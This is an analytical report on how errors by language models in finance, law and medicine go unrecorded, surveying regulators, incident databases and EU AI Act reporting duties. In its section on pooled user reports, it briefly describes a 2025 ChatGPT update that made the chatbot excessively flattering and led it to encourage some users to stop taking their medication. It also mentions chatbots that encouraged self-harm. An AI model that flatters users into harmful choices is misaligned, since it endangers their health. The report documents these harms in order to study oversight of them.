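If the letter had misstated the charge on a bank account, credit card or mortgage, the client could have complained to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The bureau forwards complaints to the company concerned and publishes them in a searchable database, including the customer's description of the problem if she agrees. Other bodies handle complaints about funds bought through a broker.

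The database records the company, the product and the type of problem, but has no field for the software that produced an answer. A search for "chatbot" finds only complaints from customers who knew they were talking to one, so it would miss the client with the fee letter, who did not know. Credit reports also accounted for more than four fifths of the roughly 3.2 million complaints the bureau received in 2024, so a modest rise in complaints about wrong answers on fees would be easy to miss.

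The bureau is much weaker than it was. From early 2025 its leadership tried to dismiss most of the staff, which led to a long court fight. Software can forward complaints to companies with little human help, but someone has to read them to notice a new kind of error. The database is therefore more useful for helping researchers find individual cases than for giving early warning.

### Bank examiners and the rules for models

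If a bank had sent the letter, examiners might look at the software itself. Until 2026, their main guidance on models was SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the supervisor of national banks, issued in 2011. It asked banks to have models validated independently and to keep comparing the models' predictions with actual outcomes. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2 (Federal Reserve, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, 2026).

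The new guidance does not cover language models. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates, and explicitly excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance is also mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for not following it. Roval AI's *SR 26-2 lands* (2026) points to a footnote under which a bank's own governance should determine the controls for tools outside the guidance. In April the agencies also planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

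Leaving language models out is a loss, because the old method suits the fee letter quite well. A bank can extract every fee, date and interest rate from the letter and compare them with its own records, although it can't compare the whole letter with an outcome, as it can with a forecast of loan defaults.

The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November 2026 with *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for its examiners. The OCC took the term "super intelligence" from an executive order and uses it to mean AI, including quite ordinary systems. The framework covers customer service, credit decisions, payments and fraud detection. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), monitoring may address average performance and rare events that could cause material harm, and a bank's internal reports may include incidents and compensation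 to customers. But the framework sets no enforceable requirements, and most of its controls are things a bank "may" do.

A drafting tool might also get little attention. The OCC suggests that banks classify systems by the consequences of failure, how much authority the systems are given and how closely people oversee them. It says a simple agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model "limited to internal drafting assistance" (OCC, 2026). A bank could reasonably describe the tool behind the fee letter that way. An adviser read and approved the draft, which would lower the tool's risk rating even though his check failed.

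Examiners had started to ask about AI in routine bank examinations by June 2026, according to *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (PYMNTS, 2026). In October, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reported that regulators were stepping up their efforts. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) describes the questions, document requests and risk tiers that examiners may now use at state agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks. An examiner who asks for a list of AI tools, picks the drafting tool and checks fifty of its letters against the fund documents has a fair chance of finding a common error.

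Making the bank act on what the examiner finds may be harder. The OCC now limits formal criticism to practices that meet a listed standard and ties it to financial risk, according to Compliance Alliance's *OCC Acts to Improve Transparency and Consistency to Bank Enforcement*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee asked regulators to drop such limits because they could obstruct oversight of risks from AI. She was concerned with cyberattacks, but her argument may be stronger for client letters, because a cyberattack can threaten a bank's finances, whereas several hundred clients who each pay $1,000 too much do not.

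### The SEC

Many American financial advisers work for investment advisory firms, which are supervised by the SEC or a state instead of FINRA. These firms do not send the SEC quarterly complaint statistics like FINRA's, so examinations matter more. *SEC's 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus* (Almazora, 2026) reports that the SEC's examination priorities for 2027 include both conflicts of interest over fees and threats from AI. Even without asking about AI, an examiner could find fees that a language model had misstated by comparing the fees in a firm's letters with those its clients paid.

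*The SEC Says Don't Wait for AI Guidance* (The Professions Cloud, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the SEC's director of investment management told advisers not to wait for guidance on AI. Existing law is strict enough to cover the fee letter. An adviser has a fiduciary duty to put the client's interests first, and the SEC can bring a case over a misleading statement that was merely careless, so blaming the model would be a weak defence.

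### Incidents in which nothing breaks

Banks also have to report serious operational problems quickly. In the United States, they must tell their regulator about a serious breach within 36 hours, according to *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026). These rules cover cyberattacks and failed systems, so a bank would not have to report errors made by a drafting tool that is running normally.

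The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers, investment firms and most other financial companies. A firm must notify its regulator within four hours of classifying an incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it. It must then send a fuller report within 72 hours and a final report, including the cause, about a month later. This is faster than any reporting in medicine and would produce useful information about language models if their errors counted as reportable incidents.

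A wrong fee in a letter written by a language model probably isn't an incident under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). DORA defines an incident as an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's network and information systems and harms its data or services. When the letter went out, the software was online, nobody had broken in, and the fund's records still showed the correct fee of 1.5%. A supervisor could argue that the false figure damages the integrity of the firm's data, but the model was working much as designed when it produced the error.

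The size of the loss is a smaller obstacle. Apart from some malicious intrusions, an incident is major if it affects critical services and crosses at least two thresholds, including a cost to the firm of more than €100,000 and a duration of more than 24 hours. Repaying 300 clients €1,000 each would cross the cost threshold, and an error that went unnoticed for months would cross the duration threshold. DORA also lets firms combine smaller incidents with the same apparent cause. The rules could therefore deal with the fee letters fairly well if regulators stated that materially wrong information sent to many clients is an incident, even when every system is running.

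### Managers and the ombudsman in Britain

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) regulates AI mainly through its existing rules. In January 2026 Parliament's Treasury Committee criticised this as too passive and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year, including how much assurance senior managers need about the systems they use.

The senior managers regime, which also applies to firms' use of AI agents, makes named executives responsible for particular parts of a firm, and the FCA can punish one who failed to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach. The Consumer Duty requires firms to monitor whether their retail customers are getting good outcomes. Together these rules give the manager in charge of client letters a strong reason to check the letters. A record of sensible checks is her best defence if something goes wrong, though she might worry that an audit of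 the drafting tool would produce evidence against her.

A British client first complains to the firm, which normally has eight weeks to reply. If she is still dissatisfied, she can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service for free. An ombudsman decides what is fair, and the firm must comply if the client accepts the decision. The ombudsman can award compensation for the fee letter without finding out how the firm produced it, which helps the client but reveals nothing new about the tool.

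The service publishes its ombudsmen's final decisions, naming the firm but not the client. These decisions are the closest equivalent in finance to the court orders on invented citations. But most complaints end earlier, without a published decision, either because the firm pays and the client has little reason to continue, or because both sides accept an investigator's opinion.

### How much firms use language models

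Almazora reports that a quarter of FINRA's member firms have told the regulator they use generative AI, twice the share of a year earlier. According to FINRA, the most common use is summarising documents and extracting information from them. *Why AI has eclipsed cyberattacks as firms' top compliance problem* (Sagalow, 2026) describes a July 2026 survey in which 85% of firms called AI a top compliance priority, compared with 37% for cybersecurity.

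In the earlier survey, more than six in ten financial professionals believed that flawed AI content had reached a client. FINRA's 25% figure is compatible with that result because it counts firms rather than individual professionals. Many of those firms are tiny, and one large bank can employ more advisers than a thousand small brokerages. FINRA's figure also leaves out advisers who use personal chatbot accounts without their firm's knowledge.

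### Cases that name AI

Most American enforcement cases that mention AI concern companies' claims about it. In 2024 two advisory firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a combined $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. In 2025 the SEC and prosecutors accused the founder of Nate, a shopping app, of raising more than $42 million by presenting human work as automation. These cases protect investors from exaggeration, but they don't measure how often a real AI tool gives clients wrong answers.

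A second group of cases involves real losses from other kinds of model. Two Sigma, an investment firm, agreed in January 2025 to pay $90 million in penalties after failing for years to fix known weaknesses in its trading models. An employee's unauthorised changes to the models cost some clients about $165 million, which the firm repaid. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest paid Massachusetts $2.5 million over claims that included unfair results from its automated lending decisions. These cases show that regulators can investigate a faulty model when the losses are large or affect a protected group, but neither concerned text that a language model wrote for a client.

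No financial regulator in the United States, Britain or the European Union appears to have publicly punished a firm in 2025 or 2026 because a language model gave a client a wrong answer. Most documented errors come from tests. In November 2025 the British consumer group Which? asked chatbots how to invest a £25,000 annual allowance for tax-free savings accounts. The allowance was £20,000, but neither ChatGPT nor Microsoft's Copilot pointed this out. A saver who followed their advice could have broken the tax rules, though nobody lost money in the test.

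Errors are easier to document when the client uses the software directly. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its website chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The passenger had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, whereas the client with the fee letter has only the letter, signed by her adviser.

### Why so few cases are public

The idea that language models have done little harm in finance so far doesn't fit well with what financial professionals believe about their own firms. It is still partly plausible, because many firms use the models mainly for internal work, and a mistake in an internal summary may never affect a client.

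Good controls are a less convincing explanation. Some large firms probably catch most errors, but clear policies on human oversight are too scarce to assume that the whole industry does.

Confidential supervision hides some cases. Examination reports and supervisory letters are "non-public OCC information", according to *US community banks seeking ties would be relieved of curbs* (Roland, 2026). If an OCC examiner found the 300 fee letters and the bank quietly repaid its clients, the public would probably never hear of it, and neither would another bank using the same tool. In August 2026 the OCC proposed letting community banks that seek partnerships share such information with other banks, but this would not create a general warning system. But confidentiality can't explain the lack of cases among published ombudsman decisions and consumer complaints.

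Language model errors are probably hard to find mainly because records do not name the tool, a problem that affects every channel. Suppose a firm sends 50,000 letters that a model drafted, and 100 of them misstate a fee. If one in ten of the affected clients notices and half of those complain in writing, FINRA receives five complaints about fees, spread over a year and several advisers, with no mention of AI. Courts can order a lawyer to explain an invented citation, but even they often fail to identify the tool that produced it.

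Regulators could find out fairly cheaply how much harm is missing from these records. FINRA could ask twenty firms that keep logs to match last year's written complaints with the documents their models drafted. If hardly any matched, there would be much stronger evidence that the models cause little harm. If complaints about fees clustered around one product, FINRA would have found a fault that no single client could have identified.

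## Public databases of AI incidents

Public AI incident databases include an event only after somebody has publicly connected it with AI, whereas financial records rarely show whether a language model wrote a faulty text. The databases cover every industry and anyone can search them, so they are useful for finding examples. However, they can't reliably show how often doctors, lawyers or financial advisers make mistakes with language models, because most such mistakes never reach the news.

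### How an event becomes an entry

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on volunteers and human editors. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the database had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors send in an article they happened to read, though some use keyword alerts.

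An editor then decides whether the article describes an incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) gives editors five questions: Is there a specific event? Can the editor identify an AI system? Did the system help to cause the harm? Was there real harm or a credible near miss? Is the evidence adequate? A public allegation is enough, and editors don't investigate whether it is true, which is why many titles contain "reportedly" or "allegedly". The editor adds later articles, lawsuits and sanctions to the existing incident instead of creating a new one.

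The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, uses software to compile its AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor from news articles. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a commercial news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. The OECD takes the groups tagged with AI topics, about 1,000 a day. One language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger one labels the rest as incidents, hazards or unrelated events. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the most common label, so it is labelled a hazard if two of its three articles describe one. Another model writes the summary and adds labels such as the type of harm, its severity and the country.

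To limit duplicates, the software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new entry's, and a language model judges whether any of them belongs with it. But the software adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to appear as separate events. This is a serious weakness for court cases, because a judge may punish a lawyer months after the faulty filing.

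The AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) Repository also accepts submissions from the public, according to Sidhu and colleagues. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to sort the AIID's reports under five classification schemes, as MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes. The tracker collects no incidents of its own, so if it shows the same trend as the AIID, that is not independent confirmation.

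By Mengesha and colleagues' count, the AI Incident Database (AIID) had 1,460 incidents in spring 2026, and the OECD monitor had 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards. AIID entry numbers have since reached at least 1,783, which appears on the database's *Chatbot developers* page. The OECD's *AIM* listed about 17,629 incidents and hazards in mid-September, but another OECD listing with newer entries showed only about 17,048, so the total isn't stable.

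### Near misses

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) reports that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. The databases still differ, especially on near misses. The AIID counts a near miss only if something outside the system prevented the harm. A worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot is a near miss, but a shutdown by the robot's own safety system usually isn't. The OECD uses "incident" only for actual harm and "hazard" for anything that could plausibly lead to harm. The EU's AI Act likewise uses "serious incident" only for actual harm. AIAAIC includes events that could cause harm, but only if they are sudden and have become public.

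Suppose a newspaper reports on the tool that drafts discharge summaries. The databases would probably classify the story as follows.

| What the newspaper reports | AIID | OECD monitor | AIAAIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hospital doctor adds the missing allergy before signing | Normally not an incident | Hazard | Unclear |
| A pharmacist stops the prescription in time | Incident, as a near miss | Hazard | Probably an incident |
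| The patient has an allergic reaction | Incident | Incident | Incident |
| An expert warns that such tools could omit allergies | Issue, not an incident | Hazard | Not an incident |

Errors that professionals catch in drafts are probably the most common near misses in licensed work, and the AIID mostly leaves them out. Under Atherton and McGregor's rule for legal errors, an invented citation becomes an incident when a lawyer files it in court or a client relies on it. If the lawyer catches it in a private draft, it is normally a product error. The rule keeps the database manageable, but it excludes errors that a vendor could learn from before anyone is harmed.

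The OECD's "hazard" category, by contrast, includes statements that don't describe a fault anyone could fix. In mid-September, these included a warning by China's security minister about foreign spies and a call for regulation by the UN's human rights chief.

News reports may not contain enough information to apply even a clear definition. In an older set of labels on AI Incident Database entries, reviewers found that 41 incidents had caused harm and 15 were near misses, but they couldn't tell which applied to another 44.

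### Causes, harms and report forms

Some schemes classify AI incidents by cause and others by harm. Goals, Methods and Failures, which covers causes, records the system's purpose, its technology and the technical fault, and marks each label as "known" or "potential". MIT's causal scheme covers whether a person or the AI caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after release. A scheme for harms from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. MIT's scheme for harms has seven broad areas of risk and 24 narrower ones.

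The classification schemes would label the allergic reaction as an unintentional, tangible harm to health, caused by AI after release. Those labels would be accurate, but the vendor could not tell from them whether the model had dropped the allergy or never received it. Using several schemes together is reasonable because each records different information, but Sidhu and colleagues note that nobody has applied any of them to the whole AIID, so a count by category may cover only part of the database.

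Sidhu and colleagues also compared report forms from the European Commission, the OECD and CSET, and the differences would matter for the discharge summary. The Commission's form has an undefined "end date" field, which could mean the day the vendor fixed the software or the day, perhaps months later, when the hospital corrected the last faulty summary. The form's description of who was harmed focuses on users, but here the user is the doctor, and the patient has the reaction. The OECD's form also covers other affected groups.

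The Commission first asks open questions about causes, such as "What went wrong with the system?", and leaves a firm answer until the final report. The OECD offers categories from the start, including over-reliance, misuse and human error. The Commission's approach suits the discharge summary case better, since the hospital won't know why the allergy is missing until the vendor has checked its logs. However, a box for over-reliance would prompt the hospital to record whether the doctor had checked the draft.

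What counts as one incident remains unsettled. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a single fault that removes allergies from 300 summaries is one incident or 300. Counting it as one is more useful for investigating the fault, but measuring harm requires the number of affected patients, so a good record would include both.

### Two cases, counted differently

The AIID has one entry for *United States v. Farris*, the appeal in which a court-appointed lawyer filed briefs drafted with CoCounsel. The entry gives the incident date as 21 October 2025, although the court ruled in April 2026 and the AIID added the entry between May and July. A chart would therefore count the case in 2025 if it used incident dates, but in 2026 if it used entry dates. Charlotin's database covers court decisions, so the case belongs under April 2026 there. The OECD's software could create separate entries for the ruling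 and any later discipline of the lawyer, or no entry at all if its models classified a delayed appeal as outside the OECD's listed harms.

In AIID Incident 1609, the clinical case, ChatGPT allegedly discouraged a Florida pastor from seeking care before he had a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. The allegation is enough for the AIID to list the case. The OECD would have to use its models to determine from news articles whether the chatbot had contributed to the harm or merely could have. A count of errors by doctors using AI would omit the case because its title mentions no doctor. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups it with chatbot cases involving self-harm and violence, so someone looking for a medical category would also miss it.

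### How many entries concern licensed professionals?

The AIID added 148 incidents from May to July 2026 (numbers 1471 to 1618). By a rough count based on their titles, nine of these (about 6%) concern language model errors in lawyers' work, such as invented citations. None clearly concerns a doctor or financial adviser who passed on a language model's error. The nine exclude incidents involving an Indian tribunal that relied on invented precedents, a self-represented litigant, and a report by the accounting firm KPMG with allegedly invented citations.

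If lawyers' errors made up 6% of the whole AIID, it would have about 110 such entries. The true number is probably lower, because many older incidents predate the widespread use of language models. Charlotin's database had 587 American entries involving lawyers by October 2026. The AIID is therefore missing most of the known court cases and nearly everything that happens outside court.

A keyword search would have given a worse answer, because a search for doctors also finds cases in which they were impersonated and made no clinical error. AI Incident Database (2026), for example, lists fake videos from Albania and Kosovo that used real physicians' likenesses to sell a "miracle" cream and a product for high blood pressure. Repeating the count in the OECD monitor would take much longer, because users can download at most 100 results at a time and would have to remove many duplicates by hand.

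### What reaches the news

Mengesha and colleagues describe a series of filters that an event must pass to enter a database. Somebody must notice the harm and recognise AI's part in it. A record must survive and reach someone willing to report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident. If half of the events reaching each of six filters passed it, only 1.6% of all events would enter the database (0.5^6).

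A dramatic failure that injures an articulate English speaker has the best chance of appearing in a public database. The invented fee letter has almost no chance, because even if the client notices the wrong charge, she will probably blame her adviser, and a newspaper is unlikely to cover a $1,000 error. Even AI products that a regulator is watching may barely appear. The May to July batch contains one entry about TruDi, the surgical navigation system, for one patient's stroke, while the FDA has received at least 100 reports about the product since its maker added AI.

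Editors' interests also affect the totals. About 15 of the 148 new entries concern Kosovo, more than the number about lawyers' errors, because Atherton saw reports of fake election videos there and searched the local press for earlier ones. The search preserved cases that the international press had largely ignored, but the higher count doesn't mean that AI causes more harm in Kosovo than in law firms. According to Atherton's earlier roundup, the AIID added 108 incidents in the three months to January 2026. It added 148 in the three months to July, and this 37% rise may be due as much to the editors' research as to AI.

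Mengesha et al. interviewed 42 people who work on AI risk and found that compliance teams at financial firms, for lack of better sources, depended on news links that coworkers shared informally.

### From counts to trends

Mengesha and colleagues describe four problems with raw counts. Analysts define events inconsistently. A higher count may reflect wider use of a product rather than greater danger. People mistake missing data for an absence of harm, and the totals depend heavily on who reports.

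The proposed remedy begins with a precise question in the form "Among [S] that [O], how many [R] per [T]?", where the letters stand for subject, opportunity, risk event and timeframe. For example, a hospital could ask, "Among summaries that a language model drafted for patients with a recorded drug allergy, how many omitted the allergy per quarter?" The analyst then estimates harm and exposure (the denominator) separately in two periods. If direct measurements are unavailable, the analyst can combine indirect sources or ask experts for a range, and can decline to answer if that range is too wide.

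The result falls into one of five categories. A trend is "escalating" if harm per use rises while exposure grows or stays level. It is "mitigating" if exposure rises but harm per use does not, "concentrating" if exposure falls but harm per use does not, and "receding" if neither gets worse. Otherwise it is "unclassifiable".

Mengesha and colleagues applied this to Americans' conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm, and asked how often the chatbot encouraged the user or failed to discourage them. The databases were little help. The OECD monitor had 77 matching entries for 2025, but only three individual cases remained after the researchers removed duplicates and general stories. The AIID had 12 matches, and the estimated harm count ranged from 10,014 to 110,025 because two of them described large-scale harm rather than single cases.

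The researchers therefore relied mainly on figures from OpenAI. They estimated that relevant conversations rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025, and harmful ones from 2.4 million to 4 million. Because the harmful share fell from 60% to about 33%, they classified the trend as mitigating, even though the number of harmful conversations grew by two thirds. When they allowed for uncertainty, "mitigating" received a weight of only 59%.

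Even that may be too strong, because the researchers calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying the number of relevant ones by OpenAI's estimates of how often its models responded badly. The falling share therefore mostly reflects OpenAI's own tests, which used especially difficult conversations. The researchers also assumed that other companies' chatbots behaved the same way.

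The method worked better for self-driving cars, because American companies must report certain crashes. Recorded incidents rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the estimated distance driven rose faster, so the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles. Two other questions, about AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial firms and about deepfake scams, could not be classified.

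Comparing incident counts from two periods removes reporting bias only if the bias is the same in both. Publicity can change that bias within weeks, as it can for reports of adverse drug reactions, so trends in news-based data should be treated with as much suspicion as totals.

### Pooling reports from the people affected

*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) proposes collecting first-hand reports from people affected by one particular system, instead of relying on news coverage. An administrator pools the reports over time, and certain patterns trigger action. The administrator can be the system's owner, an organisation that uses it, or an outsider such as a regulator or charity. Because every report concerns the same system, the pooled reports can reveal a specific fault, which a collection of news stories about hundreds of systems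 rarely can.

The vaccine database VAERS already pools reports of individual cases. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed individual cases of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart. Later analysis of the pooled reports helped show that the extra risk was concentrated in younger men, which no single doctor could have established.

The example closest to licensed work is an AI scribe, a tool that drafts notes from doctors' appointments. A hospital system collects comments from the clinicians who use it, together with the drafts and the clinicians' edits. By grouping the comments, the hospital could find, for example, that the scribe tends to make mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule. It can then warn its clinicians and tell the vendor what to fix. These records would include the corrected drafts that the AI Incident Database (AIID) leaves out.

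In a hypothetical example, a charity collects reports from loan applicants to find out whether a bank's algorithm treats one group unfairly. But some groups may be more likely than others to complain. If Black applicants were twice as likely as others to report the same treatment, they would send twice as many reports per applicant even if the algorithm were fair. The proposed statistical test therefore assumes a limit on how much reporting rates can differ between groups.

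Dai and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update from OpenAI that made ChatGPT excessively flattering. The chatbot encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Users complained on social media, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Likes and reposts were a crude way of pooling these complaints, but they worked because the fault affected almost everyone and made entertaining screenshots, neither of which is true of a missing penicillin allergy.

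Self-selected reports can be noisy, and people can send false ones to damage a product. If a hospital's doctors sent 20 genuine reports a month about a drafting tool, ten people working for a rival vendor could raise the total to 70 by sending five false ones each. False reports are easier to block in licensed work, because a hospital knows who its doctors are and can require the reference number of a real output. These checks would stop most outsiders, but not doctors who dislike the tool and agree to report every clumsy phrase, which would resemble the "review bombing" that Dai and colleagues mention. Each of those reports might be accurate, so the hospital would have to check a sample for seriousness as well as truth.

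Underreporting may be a bigger problem than false reports. Most drug reactions go unreported, and many people may not know they can report problems with an AI system. The organization running a database may also be unable or unwilling to act on reports. A vendor that runs its own database can keep embarrassing findings to itself, while outside projects often depend on grants and disappear when the money runs out. A hospital has good reason to act on its own doctors' reports, but a medical regulator could pool reports from many hospitals and would have more secure funding than a charity.

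## Laws that require AI incidents to be reported

Public databases include an error only if somebody publicises it, but a law can require the company behind the product to report it. According to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, only China and the European Union required incident reports for general-purpose AI in July 2025. California and New York have since passed their own laws. These laws will probably reveal little about mistakes in medicine, law and finance. The American laws focus on catastrophes, and the European law excludes most of the tools that doctors, lawyers and financial advisers use.

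### What the EU AI Act requires

Most duties in the AI Act of 2024 concern "high-risk" systems. A system is high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products, such as many medical devices, or if its use is listed in Annex III. The main duties fall on the "provider", the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. For a drafting tool, that is usually the vendor.

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor a high-risk system for as long as it is in use. The provider must "actively and systematically" collect and analyse data on the system's performance, so it cannot just wait for complaints, according to the current text as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The provider must also write a monitoring plan and keep it with the product's technical documentation. For example, a company that sells credit scoring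 software might plan to compare its predictions with actual defaults every quarter.

The European Commission was supposed to issue a binding template for these plans by February 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to replace it with a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027. The stated reason is to let companies tailor their monitoring, but regulators will find the results harder to compare, since one vendor may count errors per document and another per customer.

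Article 73 covers reporting. A serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

The provider must tell the national market surveillance authority, the body that polices products on sale, as soon as the provider finds that a causal link between its AI system and the incident is reasonably likely. The final deadline depends on the type of incident.

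| Event | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a serious incident that harms people's collective interests in several EU countries | 2 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first and finish it later. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures and must notify the Commission.

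The provider also has to investigate and correct the fault, but it must warn the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives software updates, configuration changes and edits to log files as examples. This is a good rule for language models, because a vendor that learns its model left out a patient's allergy will want to change the model's instructions immediately, and that could erase the faulty version. The vendor can still make the change quickly if it first saves a copy and tells the authority.

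Article 26 requires deployers, such as hospitals, courts and banks, to immediately inform the provider when they identify a serious incident, and then the distributor and the authorities. Under the draft guidance, "immediately" means within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's duties. An American hospital has ten working days to report a serious injury involving a device. The European deadline is much stricter, but a hospital won't report an injury that it never connects with the software. Deployers must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which may be too short for errors like the wrong fund charge, since a client might take a year to notice.

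Article 73 doesn't cover near misses, such as when a pharmacist catches an allergy missing from a draft. Other articles partly fill this gap by requiring providers and deployers to alert the authorities when a high-risk system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. But someone must first recognise that a few corrected drafts amount to such a risk.

### How the Commission interprets a serious incident

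The Commission published its draft guidance in September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. It had not published a final version by late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and there is no evidence that it has since. The Commission could still change the interpretations below.

Under the draft, a system causes harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without the system's error. This is true even if a professional's decision comes between the error and the harm, as when software misreads a scan and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The same rule applies to the discharge summary case.

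However, the draft excludes incidents caused by "unexpected errors by the system-users". A vendor could argue that the hospital doctor made such an error when she signed the summary without checking it. The argument would be weak, because over-reliance is one of the best-known problems with these tools and the Act requires providers to make users aware of it. But the final guidance should make clear whether the exclusion covers such cases, since vendors could otherwise use it nearly every time.

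The draft sets a much lower threshold for harm to health than for breaches of fundamental rights. Harm to health is serious if it puts someone in hospital. Breaches of fundamental rights count only if they interfere significantly with those rights "on a large scale", such as a recruitment tool that excludes candidates by ethnicity. The main test for property damage is whether it stops the owner from using the property for its purpose, and the loss should exceed 5% of the purchase price.

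Industry groups have complained that many of the definition's terms are vague (DLA Piper, 2025). Companies could therefore report too many incidents or too few. The maximum fine for failing to report is €15 million or 3% of turnover, according to Latham & Watkins, so a cautious company might report anything that could conceivably qualify.

### When the duty starts

Regulation 2026/1744 postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices.

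The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so on paper they have applied since 2 August 2026. *Article 73*, a page on the widely used online copy of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the same date. The law firm Pinsent Masons, however, includes incident reporting among the delayed rules.

Pinsent Masons is almost certainly right in practice, because Articles 72 and 73 apply only to high-risk systems, and the article that determines which systems are high-risk is in the postponed part. Until that article applies, no system legally counts as high-risk, so there are no systems to report on.

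The other reason is Article 111's exemption for older products. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules begin to apply, the Act's high-risk duties cover it only if its design changes significantly from then on. Any listed system that harms someone in early 2027 will have been on the market before December 2027.

The legislators also seem to have assumed that the two sets of rules would start together. For AI in machinery, the amending regulation calls for equivalents of Articles 72 and 73 by August 2028, to match the start of the high-risk rules. No official guidance addresses the question directly. European Commission material from September 2025 gives August 2026 as the start date for incident reports, but it predates the postponement.

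A company that wanted to report early might also have trouble finding someone to receive the report. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of their national contact points by late July 2026.

The exemption for older products will weaken the duty well after 2027. Under the amending regulation, selling a single unit before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model if the design stays the same. A vendor that first sells a credit scoring product in November 2027 could keep selling it to new banks for years without having to report incidents. Replacing the product's underlying model should count as a significant change, but it is less clear whether rewriting the model's instructions would. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch early and describe later updates as minor. Systems intended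 for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

### Which professional tools the Act covers

**Law.** Annex III lists AI that helps a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. It doesn't list a law firm's research software, even if a court uses the same product. The provider therefore has monitoring duties for the court's use but not for the firm's. This distinction is defensible because the risk is greater when a judge relies on an invented case, but courts have found far more invented cases in lawyers' filings than in rulings.

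A court that adopts a general chatbot for legal research could become its provider, because Article 25 transfers that role to anyone who changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. The original provider must then normally give the court documentation, technical access and a description of known failures. It can avoid this by clearly specifying in advance that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the terms of service might be enough, in which case the court would have to monitor a model it can't inspect.

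In finance, Annex III covers credit scoring of individuals and the pricing of life and health insurance, but generally not an adviser's drafting tool. If the provider of a listed system already has equivalent reporting duties under other EU law, Article 73 requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The draft guidance treats the duties under DORA, the EU's digital resilience law, as equivalent.

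The two laws are poorly coordinated. The draft's examples of indirect harm include a credit system that wrongly marks someone as unreliable, so the lender refuses her a loan. The provider must report a fundamental rights breach if the system does this to whole neighbourhoods, but random errors might not be reportable under either law, because DORA probably doesn't cover errors by a system that is running normally. The exception applies only to providers that have equivalent duties themselves, so it might not cover a software company that sells the scoring tool to banks.

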